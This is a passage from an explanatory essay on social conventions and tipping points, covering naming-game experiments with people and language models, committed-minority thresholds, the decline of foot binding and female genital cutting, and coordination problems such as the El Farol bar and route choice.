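On the ring, some groups matched half the time as early as the fourth round, but after 25 rounds the average match rate was still below 75%, and no name spread to more than 45% of a group. Random networks did no better. In both arrangements, about a third of the players on average used the most common name. The fully mixed groups started more slowly, because players kept meeting people who had other names in mind. By round 12, though, one name had spread to over 60% of the players, and it reached everyone between rounds 20 and 22. Every mixed group ended with a single name, including the one group of 96, which took about as long as the groups of 24.

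Everyone typing "Mary" is an equilibrium, and so is everyone typing "Sarah". The payments were the same in all three arrangements, so the difference comes from the network, which changes the patterns that can be equilibria. Suppose that on the ring a stretch of Mary players borders a stretch of Sarah players. The last Mary player has two Mary partners and two Sarah partners, and gains nothing by switching. The next player in has three Mary partners and one Sarah, and would lose by switching. Several names can therefore coexist in equilibrium on a ring. They cannot in a group where everyone can meet everyone, if each player sticks to one name. With *a* players saying Mary and *b* saying Sarah, a Mary player can meet *a* − 1 others who say Mary and *b* who say Sarah, and so gains by switching unless *a* − 1 is at least *b*. A Sarah player gains by switching unless *b* − 1 is at least *a*, and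 the two conditions cannot both hold.

In Ellison's ring, workers whose neighbors were evenly split made the safer choice, so that choice spread. All names are equally good, so the border between the players using Mary and those using Sarah has no tendency to move either way. It can still drift by chance, and a longer game might have ended with fewer names on the ring.

Centola and Baronchelli also checked whether some names had won because they were already popular. When they gave players a list of ten names in random order, the results were the same. In the groups that could type any name, players proposed more names than there were people, sometimes more than twice as many.

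After the game, every mixed-group player who answered a survey could state the common name, but none knew how many people were using it. Those groups had a convention without anything like Lewis's common knowledge.

### Planting a minority

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) used the same game to test what it takes to overturn a settled name. The experimenters recruited 194 people for ten fully mixed groups of 20 to 30 members. A match now paid 10 cents and a mismatch cost 10 cents. Some members of each group were working for the experimenters, and the ordinary players could not tell which ones. In most groups these planted members typed nothing until the others had settled on a name, with at most two exceptions. Then they all began typing one new name and kept to it until the end. The experimenters chose names that had often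 won in earlier games, so the new one was not odd in itself.

The ten groups formed five pairs, each with one group in which planted members made up less than 25% of the total and one in which they made up 25% or more. The largest minority that failed was 21% of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25%. In the five groups with smaller minorities, a few ordinary players tried the new name and then went back to the old one, and on average 6% were using the new name in the final round. Where the planted share was 25% to 27%, between 72% and 100% of the ordinary players adopted the new name, and where it was 31%, all of them did. In one pair, the group that succeeded had just one more planted member than the group that failed.

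Centola and colleagues do not report any group that went back to its old name after adopting the new one. But the trials lasted only about 45 rounds on average, and the planted members kept using the new name throughout, so the experiment does not test whether it would have lasted without them. The ten groups are also too few and too small to locate a threshold precisely. In a group of 20, the planted share can be 20% or 25%, but nothing in between.

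The old name was still a strict equilibrium for the ordinary players when the planted members began using the new one. In a group of 24 with six planted members, an ordinary player has 23 possible partners, 17 of whom still use the old name. Keeping the old name earns about 4.8 cents a round on average, and switching loses the same amount. Under the Nash condition, no ordinary player should have switched until about half the group was using the new name.

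### Why a quarter can be enough

In Centola and colleagues' model, this happens because people do not know the true shares and respond to a sample instead, as in Young's theory of the Illinois contracts. At each step, a randomly chosen speaker says the most common of the last 12 names they heard. A randomly chosen hearer remembers that name and forgets the oldest one. Planted members always say the new name. In large simulated populations, the new name takes over if planted members make up more than about 24.2% of the total. If they make up less, the old name survives for a very long time.

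Suppose that a quarter of a large population is planted to use the new name and nobody else has switched. Each name that an ordinary member hears has a one in four chance of being the new one. The chance that at least seven of the last 12 names they heard were new is 1.4%, and the chance of a six–six tie is 4.0%. If half of those with a tie say the new name, 3.4% of the ordinary members are now using it. People then hear it 27.6% of the time, which raises the share of ordinary members using it to 5.4%. As memories fill with newer observations, the share rises to 6.8%, 7.9% and 8.9%. Growth is slow for a while and then accelerates until the old name disappears. If only 20% are planted, the first step converts 1.2% of the ordinary members, and the process stalls at about 1.6%.

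Wyse and Foxall (2024), in *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions*, replaced the simulations with equations and confirmed their thresholds. Let C be the planted share, r the share of all the names people hear that are new, and Φ(r) the chance that an ordinary person who hears new names at that rate will say the new one. Once a large population has settled, what people hear must equal what people say:

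r = C + (1 − C) × Φ(r).

With a memory of 12 and C below 24.2%, this equation has a solution in which few people have converted, and the population gets stuck there. Above 24.2%, the only solution is r = 1, where everyone says the new name.

The threshold depends heavily on memory and on each name's payoff. For unequal payoffs, Centola and colleagues assumed that people multiply a name's payoff by how often they have heard it. If someone has heard the old name 60% of the time and it has a payoff of 1, its expected payoff is 0.6. A new name heard 40% of the time with a payoff of 2 has an expected payoff of 0.8, so the person switches even though most people have not.

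| Names remembered | Value of the new name compared with the old | Minority needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | any at all |
| 4 | the same | just over 10% |
| 12 | the same | 24.2% |
| 100 | the same | about 40% |
| 12 | double | under 10% |
| 12 | half | about 42% |

The first row holds because, as Wyse and Foxall point out, when people repeat the last name they heard, ordinary members convert one another in both directions at equal rates, so only the planted members have a lasting effect. Someone with a very long memory has an accurate picture of the population, and the threshold approaches the one half that the Nash condition suggests. In this model, a minority wins because people judge from few observations.

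The last row comes from the equation above, with the payoffs changed. Centola and colleagues write that a bias towards the old name requires only a marginally larger minority. That is true of a slight bias that just settles ties, which raises the threshold to about 29%. An old name worth twice as much as the new one takes a much larger minority to overturn.

Centola and colleagues estimated the figure of 12 names from the earlier naming games, so they had a prediction of about 25% before they planted anybody. The model correctly predicts about 80% of the players' choices, but almost any model would predict many of these, because most people in a settled group just repeat the group's name.

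### How long a minority has to wait

In the model, a committed minority of any size eventually wins. By luck, any number of ordinary members might hear mostly planted members for a while, all at the same time, and switch to the new name. Once everybody says the new name, nobody is left to bring the old one back, whereas the old name is never safe while even one planted member keeps talking. But a small minority may need longer than anyone will wait, the same difficulty that arose with stochastic stability in Illinois.

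The 24.2% threshold marks a sharp change in how long a minority takes to overturn a convention. Centola and colleagues simulated populations of 1,000 and measured time in rounds, with each member interacting once per round on average. After 20 rounds, even a planted group making up half the population had not converted everybody. After 45 rounds, the average length of the real trials, minorities between 25% and 30% could still fall short. After 100 rounds, nearly every minority above the threshold had won, and after 1,000 the line between failure and success lay between 24.1% and 24.2%. For trials as short as the real ones, the model therefore puts the critical size anywhere from 20% to 30%, so a minority of 21% that failed in the experiment might have done better if the trial had been repeated.

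Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, mainly studied waiting time. Their simulated people live on a grid or in a network of mostly local ties, and each adopts whichever of two behaviours has recently been more common among their neighbours. A committed minority, evenly spread at the start, needed to make up roughly 25% of the population to overturn the convention when its members stayed put. When they occasionally swapped places with a neighbour, they needed only about a tenth of that. Even a little movement exposes new neighbourhoods to the minority, and further movement adds less and less.

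Given enough time, the moving minority won in most of the settings Shymanski and colleagues simulated, so they fitted a formula to more than 350,000 runs to predict how long full adoption takes. Doubling the size of the minority cuts the predicted time by roughly two-thirds. Longer memories increase it, though each extra step of memory matters less than the one before. The formula accounts for 91% of the variation in their runs, but it has not been fitted to any human group. Nobody in the simulation prefers one behaviour or punishes those who depart from it.

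### Language models play the naming game

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated both experiments with language models. They used four models from 2023 and 2024, and each group consisted of copies of one model. In each round, two copies each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each copy received a record of its last five rounds. The instructions described a game against one other player and did not mention a group.

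With all four models, groups of 24 copies settled on a shared letter, within 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups as large as 200 also settled. Some letters won far more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for every choice, so its order cannot be the reason. In some cases, individual copies leaned towards a letter even with no record of earlier rounds. When offered the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly picked A.

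In other cases the group developed a preference although its members started neutral. When copies of the model Llama 3.1 had to choose between Q and M, they chose M 50.8% of the time in the first round, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. In the second round, most kept their letter if it had matched and switched if it had not, and the choices were again neutral. By the third round, M had 56.3% of the choices.

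The tilt toward M came from copies that had failed twice in a row. Those that had tried Q when their partner chose M, then M when their partner chose Q, chose M 55% of the time. Those with the same history but the letters swapped chose M 85% of the time, whereas a player with no preference between the letters would have chosen it 45% of the time. Testing a copy before it has any history cannot reveal this preference, because it appears only after copies have played one another. Each round then gives M more successful matches, which makes it still more popular.

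Ashery and colleagues then started groups with everyone already using one letter, and added copies that always chose the other. The share of committed copies needed to overturn the convention depended on the model and on which letter the group started with. Where any were needed, the share ranged from 2%, or one member in the group of 48 used to test that model, to 67%, a majority. Groups of Llama 3.1 that started on their less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed copies.

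Both letters have equal payoffs, and a group united on either is in a strict equilibrium. The Llama 3.1 groups left one of them anyway, so these copies were not choosing best responses, and we cannot even predict from the payoff table which conventions will last. Human players may have smaller biases of the same kind, which the naming experiments with people were not designed to detect. The four models differed so much that their thresholds are a poor guide to those of newer models, let alone people.

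### Is there a 25% rule?

The 2018 experiment became famous for its 25% tipping point. The Annenberg School for Communication's press release, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, linked the result to energy use, sexual harassment at work and exercise habits. Centola and colleagues were more careful in the article itself, writing that 25% "is not expected to be a universal value for changing social conventions".

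Özden (2024), in *Social tipping points are probably overrated*, worries about campaigners who take comfort from the figure. He objects that nobody cares what a stranger in a photograph is called, whereas eating meat or flying on holiday is part of how people live. Players also met in pairs, while people usually pick up norms from family, friends and the media, often from many people at once. And the experimenters paid players to match, whereas someone who buys an electric car or a meat substitute often pays more for it. He cites research on reusable cups that found a tipping point between 50% and 65%.

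The objection about payment is the weakest criticism of the experiment, since the payments stand in for the benefit of matching. At the start they also worked against the newcomers, because anyone who tried the new name usually lost money. But the objection is a strong reason not to apply the result to meat or cars, where the advantage of doing as others do may be small next to the price. Caring about the old practice fits into the model more easily, as a higher payoff for the old name. With a memory of 12 and an old practice worth twice as much as the new one, the model gives about 42%. A longer memory would give more, so a figure like the one for cups would not be surprising.

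Other published estimates vary just as widely. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) reports a range from 3.5% to 40%. An earlier model of the naming game, in which people pick at random among the names they have heard, gives 10%. Studies of women in corporate leadership and politics suggested 30% or 40%, but those studies were observational, so researchers could not vary the size of the minority while holding everything else fixed.

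How people meet may account for some of the spread. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, modelled conversations among several people instead of pairs. In their model, the critical minority can be very small if people are reluctant to change their views, and its size depends in a complicated way on how many people take part in each conversation. The finding about reluctance runs against the intuition that stubborn people are harder to shift, and against Centola and colleagues' model, in which a longer memory makes people slower to change and raises the threshold.

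The 2018 experiment and Shymanski and colleagues' simulations with stationary minorities both gave 25%, but this is probably a coincidence, because the simulated people had fixed neighbours and the real players met everyone. Shymanski and colleagues also cite a more useful result from *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020), where measurable features of a group predicted its tipping point. If that holds outside the laboratory, campaigners would do better to measure how much the old custom is worth to the people who follow it than to aim for a 25% minority.

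## Foot binding and female genital cutting

In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996), the political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that some customs are conventions even though they injure the people who follow them. He compared two such customs. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for about a thousand years, then mostly stopped within a generation. Female genital cutting in Africa had persisted despite laws, education campaigns and economic development.

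### Why parents bound their daughters' feet

Binding began when a girl was six to eight. Her family bent the four smaller toes of each foot under the sole and kept the foot tightly wrapped day and night until it was about four inches long. The pain lasted for years, the binding left women lame, and perhaps one girl in ten died. Mackie found that people always gave the same reason for it, that a girl needed bound feet to marry well. A missionary reported in 1865 that some Chinese parents thought the practice useless but followed it anyway.

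Mackie traced foot binding to the imperial court, where men who kept many women wanted to prevent infidelity and escape. Families hoping their daughters would marry into a higher rank copied the court, and the families below copied them. He compared this to a theatre where the front row stands up, everyone behind has to stand to see, and they keep standing after the people who started it have left.

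Efferson, Vogt and colleagues, in *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, later wrote the marriage argument as a game. They had genital cutting in mind, but it fits foot binding as well. Families meet at random to arrange marriages, and a match succeeds only if both follow the same practice. Suppose that a marriage is worth 10 to a family and the harm to its daughter costs it 4. A family's payoffs are then:

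| | The other family binds | The other family does not |
|---|---|---|
| Bind | 6 | −4 |
| Do not bind | 0 | 10 |

Everyone binding and nobody binding are both strict equilibria, but every family is better off when nobody binds. If a share x of families bind, the payoff is 10x − 4 for binding and 10(1 − x) for not binding, so binding is better as long as x is above 70%. The tipping point is therefore 30% of families stopping. More generally, if a marriage is worth b and the harm from binding is c, the tipping point is (b − c)/(2b). If campaigners convince everyone that the harm is 8 rather than 4, the tipping point falls to 10%.

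Because the tipping point is always below one half, not binding is the risk-dominant choice as well as the better one. It is therefore also stochastically stable, yet foot binding lasted a thousand years.

### What the pledges did

Manchu emperors issued edicts against foot binding in 1665 and 1847, and both failed. In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. The pledge about sons meant that daughters with unbound feet could find husbands. Chinese reformers adopted the method, and a society they founded in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The reformers also explained the harm foot binding did and told people that the rest of the world did not practice it.

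Mackie explains how this worked using two group sizes. The first is the smallest group whose members gain by pledging together, even though their children have fewer people to marry. The second is the tipping point, at which families outside the group gain by joining. A group that has reached the first size but not the second has a reason to campaign, because each recruit widens the choice of spouses for its members' children. Successful campaigning lowers the tipping point until the group is past it.

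His main evidence is the speed of the change. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Peking, the share of girls with bound feet fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919. (These figures must be for successive generations of girls, since many of the women bound by 1889 were still alive in 1919.) A convention should produce a rapid fall after a long period of stability, as with the crop shares.

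The pledges' role in the decline of foot binding is less clear. The anthropologist Hill Gates surveyed Chinese women and found that almost none remembered receiving any propaganda against it. Binding had been more common where girls did work that was possible with bound feet, such as spinning and weaving at home, and Gates argued that it declined when factory goods displaced that work. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, through the example of the elite, and that Gates's findings complement his own. He also pointed out that binding disappeared for good, while other customs concerning women changed unevenly.

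Both explanations may be partly right. In the game above, a daughter's lost labour lowers the payoff from binding, so a change in the work available to girls would move the tipping point with or without pledges. But Gates's evidence weakens the case for using pledges elsewhere, because Chinese villages might have stopped binding without them. The Nationalist government also banned binding in 1912, and Mackie notes that the ban succeeded in many places. Pledges, changes in girls' work and the ban could each have contributed to the fall to zero in Tinghsien by 1919.

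### The same remedy for genital cutting

Female genital cutting means removing or injuring part of a girl's external genitals for non-medical reasons. In its most severe form, infibulation, the wound is closed, leaving only a small opening. It can cause infection, infertility and death in childbirth. More than 200 million women have undergone some form of cutting, according to UNICEF figures reported in *Changing Harmful Norms* (La Ferrara, 2025).

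Mackie thought families were caught in the same trap. He cited a 1980 survey of 110 Somali university students in which 60% of the women wanted to abolish the practice and 66% planned to have it done to their daughters, so at least 26% of the women were in both groups. The sample was small and far from typical, but that combination is hard to explain if people simply do what they prefer.

Mackie recommended pledges like those in China. In 1998, he learned that villagers in Senegal had already invented the method without knowing his theory. Development agencies then built programmes around it. Their staff persuade as many families in a community as they can to stop cutting, and those families announce their decision publicly at a celebration, in the hope that the rest will follow.

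### Forty-five communities in Sudan

If cutting were a convention of this kind, either nearly all or almost none of the families in a group that marries among itself should cut, because the 70% mixture in the game is unstable. Rates could still differ widely between groups. Efferson and colleagues wrote that nobody had clearly tested this prediction, although agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programmes that assumed it.

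They tested it in 2013 in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira. Parents may mislead interviewers about cutting, so the researchers looked for physical signs. Girls there are typically cut by the summer before they start school. Relatives nearly always put henna on a girl's feet when she is cut, and at no other time in her childhood. The henna stays on her toenails for weeks. Photographers took pictures of the feet of about 2,300 girls starting school, and doctors asked each girl during the usual medical examination whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting.

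One community had a rate of 100%, and the others were spread well between 0 and 100%, with no gap between a high group and a low one. Efferson and colleagues compared a statistical model in which all communities were alike, one with a high type and a low type, and one in which every community had its own rate. The third fitted far better than the others, even after a penalty for its much greater complexity.

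A community might contain two separate marriage pools, one for families who cut and one for families who do not. To check for this, the researchers asked 2,458 adults whether their family would refuse a marriage because of the other family's practice. In every community, some said yes and others said no. No mixture of cutting and non-cutting families was stable, even in a larger model where families could choose whether to insist on marrying into families with the same practice and could sort themselves into separate pools.

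They also gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how people pair pictures with positive and negative words. Communities with more cutting had more favourable attitudes towards it. Two rival norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but the scores formed a single cluster centred close to neutral.

The attitude test is weaker evidence than the cutting rates. Under Mackie's theory, people can turn against a custom long before they give it up, which is why he advised reformers to measure attitudes first. Scores near neutral are therefore compatible with a trap. The measured rates could also be too low if some families wait to cut a girl until after she has started school. A community in the middle of a rapid change would have an intermediate rate, although it would be strange to find 44 of 45 communities at that stage at once.

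Efferson and colleagues concluded that communities as a whole were not stuck in a cutting equilibrium. They did not conclude that marriage prospects are irrelevant, since some families in every community insisted on a match. They had not studied any programme, and Efferson told a reporter, Dewedar, that the results could not show whether one intervention worked better than another.

### How differences between people change the prediction

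The all-or-none prediction depends on treating every family as alike. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how much the outcome can change when people differ. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. In one example, 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99 are in a square where a riot might start. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with a threshold of 1, then the next, until all 100 are rioting.

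Now replace the person whose threshold is 1 with somebody whose threshold is 2. The first person breaks a window and nobody joins in. The two crowds are almost identical, but a newspaper would describe one as a mob and the other as solid citizens watching a troublemaker. In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose threshold is r or less, the share acting in the next period is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

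and the process stops where F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When their spread, measured by the standard deviation, was just below 12.2, about six people rioted. Just above it, nearly everyone did.

By the same calculation, change can stop half-way through a village. Suppose that 50 of 100 families would stop cutting once 5% had stopped, and the other 50 once 95% had. In the marriage game, the first group rates the harm of cutting at 9 and the second rates its benefit at 9. Once five families in the first group stop, the other 45 follow, and the change ends there. A campaign would then have to persuade 45 families in the second group directly before the last five would follow.

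A village can therefore have an intermediate rate of cutting even if every family tends to conform, provided that families also disagree about the practice itself. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the Sudanese results show people ignoring their neighbours. But it gives little reason to expect that a small intervention could set off widespread abandonment, because a village stable at 50% has already had whatever cascade its families' thresholds allow.

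### Whom to persuade first

Efferson, Vogt and Fehr used models of this kind to estimate how many more families abandon a practice after a programme persuades some to do so, in *The promise and the peril of using social influence to reverse harmful traditions*. They found that starting with the most willing families is usually a mistake.

Suppose that 50 of 100 families are willing to stop cutting once 20% have stopped, that the other 50 are more reluctant and would stop only once 60% have, and that a programme can persuade any 20 families to stop for good. If it persuades 20 willing families, the other 30 willing families follow, but no more do, and 50 families continue cutting. If it picks 20 at random, ten from each half, the remaining 40 willing families follow, which brings the total to 60, and then everyone else stops. Persuading 20 reluctant families would also work. Starting with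 the willing does worse because the programme persuades families who would have followed anyway and leaves all the reluctant ones to social influence.

However, reluctant families may not respond to the programme. In a field experiment in 122 Sudanese communities, the people most in favour of cutting were the least likely to respond. If reluctant families ignore the programme in the example, a random sample gives only ten converts, too few to make anyone else switch, and starting with willing families works better. In simulations by Efferson and colleagues, the choice of target in this case made little difference to how many others followed. People's prior attitudes to the practice mattered most.

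A random sample was still the safest choice when like-minded people mostly mixed with each other, because it put some converts in every social circle. Programmes have tended instead to work with communities already inclined to stop. The University of Zurich said after the Sudanese study that public declarations, similarly, may simply gather the families who had already made up their minds.

Cutting can also come to mark group identity, and outside pressure can then strengthen the practice. In 1956 a council of local leaders in the Meru district of Kenya, whom many saw as tools of the colonial government, banned genital cutting. Thousands defied the ban over the next three years, and some girls cut each other with razor blades.

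### Custom or approval

The explanation so far assumes that families conform because they want to match what others do. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Cristina Bicchieri distinguished rules of that kind from rules that people would like to break. A driver who expects others to keep left wants to keep left too, even if nobody would disapprove of doing otherwise. Someone in a clean park may want to drop litter but refrain because others would think badly of it. Bicchieri calls the first kind of rule a convention and the second a social norm, which people follow partly because they expect that others think they should and may punish them if they don't.

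If disapproval lowers a person's payoff, obeying a social norm is also a Nash equilibrium, so the definition cannot distinguish social norms from coordination. To tell them apart, researchers have to change what people believe about others' approval without changing others' behaviour, or the reverse.

An experiment in Somalia came close to doing this. For *Changing Harmful Norms through Information and Coordination*, Gulesci, Ferreira and colleagues held meetings with more than 8,000 people in 141 communities. Participants voted anonymously on whether to abolish infibulation and guessed how many others would vote to abolish it. On average, their guesses were too low. In some communities the meeting then ended. In others, the organisers announced the result, asked people to show their support publicly by stepping into a circle, or did both.

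Announcing the vote reduced infibulation by 39% two years later. La Ferrara, one of the researchers, also reports that 5.4% of daughters had been infibulated or were due to be where the meeting ended without an announcement. The share was 1.8 percentage points lower where the vote was announced, a difference just short of the usual standards of statistical significance. The effect was much clearer on the share of daughters whose parents had not cut them and did not plan to, which rose from 3.6% to almost 7%.

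Public declarations, the remedy closest to Mackie's, had no effect on average. They seemed to help where people had expected plenty of support, with 2.1% of daughters infibulated, against 4.9% without a declaration. Where people had expected less support, the rates were 5.4% with a declaration and 3.8% without, so a public show of hands may do harm when participants fear that few others will join them.

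These results suggest that expected approval matters, since the announcement revealed people's opinions but did not directly change anyone's marriage prospects. But they are a poor test of whether pledges work against a settled custom. In the comparison communities, 89% of daughters had received or were due to receive a milder cut, so most families had already given up infibulation.

Evidence from Ethiopia is weaker. In *Does it matter what others think?*, Gichohi, Kotsadam and colleagues (2025) surveyed 3,145 parents in five regions. Almost half of those who opposed cutting had a daughter who had been cut, and most parents overestimated local support for it. About two and a half years later, interviewers told some of the parents how many people in a nearby community opposed cutting. Parents' stated beliefs about their neighbours did not change. Fathers became 8 percentage points less likely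 to plan to cut a daughter, but this result only partly held after correction for testing several outcomes, and mothers' plans did not change. A short script about a nearby community may not be enough to change parents' beliefs about their own.

### A milder cut in Somalia

Most Somali families moved from infibulation to a less invasive form of cutting rather than straight to no cutting. Until the late 1980s, virtually every girl who was cut underwent infibulation, known there as the Pharaonic cut. In the early 1990s, families switched sharply to the milder form, called Sunna, at about the time religious leaders began to disown infibulation. In survey figures from *A Stepping-Stone Approach to Norm Transitions* (Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues, 2025), 64% of women with the Pharaonic cut reported health complications, compared with 12% of women with the milder one.

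Campaigners disagree about whether to accept a milder form. It might make the last step easier, or it might remove the urgency and become permanent. Gulesci and colleagues, among them the Peyton Young of the crop-share study, worked out when each happens. Every choice has a value of its own, u, and a penalty, s, for each kind of person who disapproves of it. Write L for the harsh practice, M for the milder one and H for none, and let pⱼ be the share of people choosing j. Choosing i is then worth

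uᵢ − Σ sⱼᵢ pⱼ.

Suppose families value the harsh practice at 0, the milder cut at 3 and stopping altogether at 5. People who follow the harsh practice impose a penalty of 2 on the milder cut and 6 on stopping. When everyone follows the harsh practice, stopping is worth 5 − 6 = −1 and the milder cut is worth 3 − 2 = 1, so families switch to the milder cut, which is better than the 0 they get from the harsh practice. If people who use the milder cut then impose a penalty of 1 on stopping, stopping is worth 4, more than the milder cut's 3, and families stop. If that penalty is 3, stopping is worth only 2, and families keep the milder cut.

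The milder cut can serve as a stepping stone only if the penalty for moving directly from the Pharaonic cut to no cutting is greater than the penalties for the two smaller steps combined. In an earlier version of *A Stepping Stone Approach to Understanding Harmful Norms*, Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2021) thought that this might hold in some communities. The 2025 version concludes that it does not, and that the milder cut is likely to become the new norm. The survey answers also suggest this. Among respondents, 69% thought that parents who chose the Pharaonic cut would be unhappy if their son married an uncut girl, and 53% thought that they would be unhappy if he married a girl with the milder cut. For parents who chose the milder cut, 55% thought that they would be unhappy with an uncut daughter-in-law. These figures are shares of people, not sizes of penalties, but they do not suggest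 that the two smaller steps together are easier than the direct move.

Simulations with the estimated penalties also settle on the milder cut. But when Gulesci and colleagues moved 10% of the simulated population from the milder cut to none, the whole population went on to abandon cutting. So few Somali families had stopped cutting by the time of the survey that this tipping point is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Announcing the votes, the most successful treatment in the field experiment, raised the share of daughters left uncut by about three percentage points.

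## A crowded bar and a choice of roads

Swedish drivers and Somali families had reasons to do what the people around them did, but people often want to avoid what everyone else is choosing. The economist W. Brian Arthur based an example of this on El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 of them turn up. They cannot consult one another and know only how many came in past weeks. Each person goes if they expect fewer than 60 and stays at home if they expect more.

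The bar has many equilibria. If the same 59 people always go and the other 41 never do, nobody gains by switching alone, because the 59 enjoy their evening and a 60th guest would make the bar too crowded to enjoy. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ ways to choose the 59, and the payoffs give no reason to expect one group rather than another.

On the road, a shared expectation comes true, since everyone keeps left if everyone expects it. At the bar, a shared forecast of attendance is always wrong, because people who share it all do the same thing and attendance is either 0 or 100. If they all expect 35, all of them go, and if they all expect 67, nobody does. Nash's rational players were supposed to work out one prediction that none of them had reason to act against, but no single forecast of attendance meets that condition for everyone at the bar.

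### A bar full of rules of thumb

Arthur concluded that people in this position have to guess, and he simulated their guessing. He wrote several dozen simple forecasting rules and gave each of his 100 simulated people a random selection of them (6, 12 or 23 in different runs). Suppose attendance in the last five weeks was 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35. One rule repeats last week's figure and forecasts 35. Another repeats the figure from five weeks ago and forecasts 76. A third takes the mirror image of last week's figure around 50 and forecasts 65. Each week, everyone follows whichever of their own rules has been most accurate so far, then updates the accuracy record of every rule they hold.

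Average attendance always converged to 60, but weekly attendance kept fluctuating around that average. Regular cycles did not last, because people who spotted one acted on it. If several people expected a crowd because there had been one three weeks earlier, they stayed at home and the crowd did not appear. On average, 40% of the forecasting rules in use predicted more than 60 people and 60% predicted fewer, but the rules in each group kept changing.

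Arthur argues that the split corrects itself. If 70% of people used rules that forecast a crowd, only about 30 would come, and the rules that had forecast low numbers would gain credibility. He admitted that this argument was not easy to make exact. It also depends on a reasonable variety of rules, because if every rule forecast fewer than 60, all 100 people would go every week.

Arthur doubted that cleverer forecasting would change the outcome. David Fogel, Kumar Chellapilla and Peter Angeline tested this in 1999 with a simulation in which simulated people developed their own forecasting models through repeated variation and selection. The simulation showed no tendency towards a stable long-run equilibrium, so the average of 60 may depend partly on Arthur's fixed set of rules.

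Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang turned the problem into a simpler game in 1997, as Arthur notes in *The El Farol Bar Problem*. In their minority game, an odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the smaller side win. With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If everyone tosses a coin, about 46.5 win on average, three or four fewer than the maximum. A split of 50 and 51 is an equilibrium, but if it persists, the same 51 players lose every round. None of them can do better by switching alone, because that would make the other side the larger one.

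### One hundred drivers and two roads

Kets, in *The Costs of Miscoordination*, treats the bar as one example of a more general class of problems. Choosing a route to work is another. Suppose 100 drivers travel between the same two towns every morning by either of two roads. Each road takes 10 minutes plus one minute for every driver on it. With 50 drivers on each, the trip takes everyone 60 minutes, and anyone who switched alone would take 61. The even split is a strict equilibrium, and it also gives the lowest average time.

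If 70 drivers start on the north road and 30 on the south road, the north road takes 80 minutes and the south road 40. Suppose one driver at a time moves to the faster road. The first cuts their journey from 80 minutes to 41, and the twentieth saves one minute. The split is then even and nobody wants to move. Moves of this kind can never lead back to an earlier arrangement, because the game has a potential function like the one for the Illinois farms.

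Suppose instead that all the drivers adjust at once, each choosing the best response to yesterday's traffic. All 100 take the south road, leaving the north road empty, and the next morning all 100 take the north road. They switch roads every day forever, and every journey takes 110 minutes. The payoffs and the starting point are the same in both versions, and only the adjustment rule differs.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that each day a share *s* of the drivers on the slower road switch. The traffic then ends up swinging, with whichever road is slower that day carrying 100/(2 − *s*) drivers. If half of them switch, the split alternates between 67 to 33 and 33 to 67. If a tenth switch, it alternates between about 53 to 47 and 47 to 53. When one road has *d* drivers more than 50 and the other *d* fewer, the average journey takes

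60 + *d*²/50 minutes.

A swing of three drivers adds about 11 seconds to a journey, and a swing of 17 adds nearly six minutes. The added time grows with the square of the swing, so small fluctuations hardly matter.

### Kahneman's magic

In the 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was one of the first to study such a problem in a laboratory. His players decided whether to enter a market that was worth entering only if not too many others did. Within a few trials, the number of entrants was within one or two of the equilibrium. *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games* (Bejarano and Shortle, 2011) quotes Kahneman's recollection that the results "struck me as magical". Neither talking to the players nor analysing their choices revealed any strategy that made sense. It took him some time to see that "the magic we were observing was an equilibrium".

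Later experiments made the game precise. A player who stays out gets a fixed payoff *v*. A player who enters gets

*v* + *r*(*c* − *m*),

where *m* is the number of entrants, *c* is the capacity of the market and *r* is a positive number that sets how much crowding matters. In every equilibrium of this game, pure or mixed, the expected number of entrants lies between *c* − 1 and *c*. Sundali and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, working with Amnon Rapoport, found that groups of 20 coordinated quickly on roughly the right total, although the players followed very different policies. Rapoport and others then studied larger groups in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, where the differences between individuals were substantial and did not shrink with practice.

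Total entry is close to capacity even when people play only once, without any chance to learn, as Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) point out in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*. They explain this with the theory of limited reasoning described earlier, in which each player responds to a mixture of people who think fewer steps ahead. An average of about 1.5 steps fits many games.

The same theory applies to Arthur's bar. Of the 100 people, about 22 do no strategic thinking and go half the time, so 11 of them go. The 33 who think one step ahead expect 50 people and go. The 25 who think two steps ahead expect 80 and stay at home. The 13 who think three steps ahead expect 55 and go. The few who think further bring attendance to 59. Nobody in this calculation holds correct beliefs about everyone else, so the players are not in equilibrium, but their mistakes offset one another and attendance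 is almost exactly what the equilibrium predicts.

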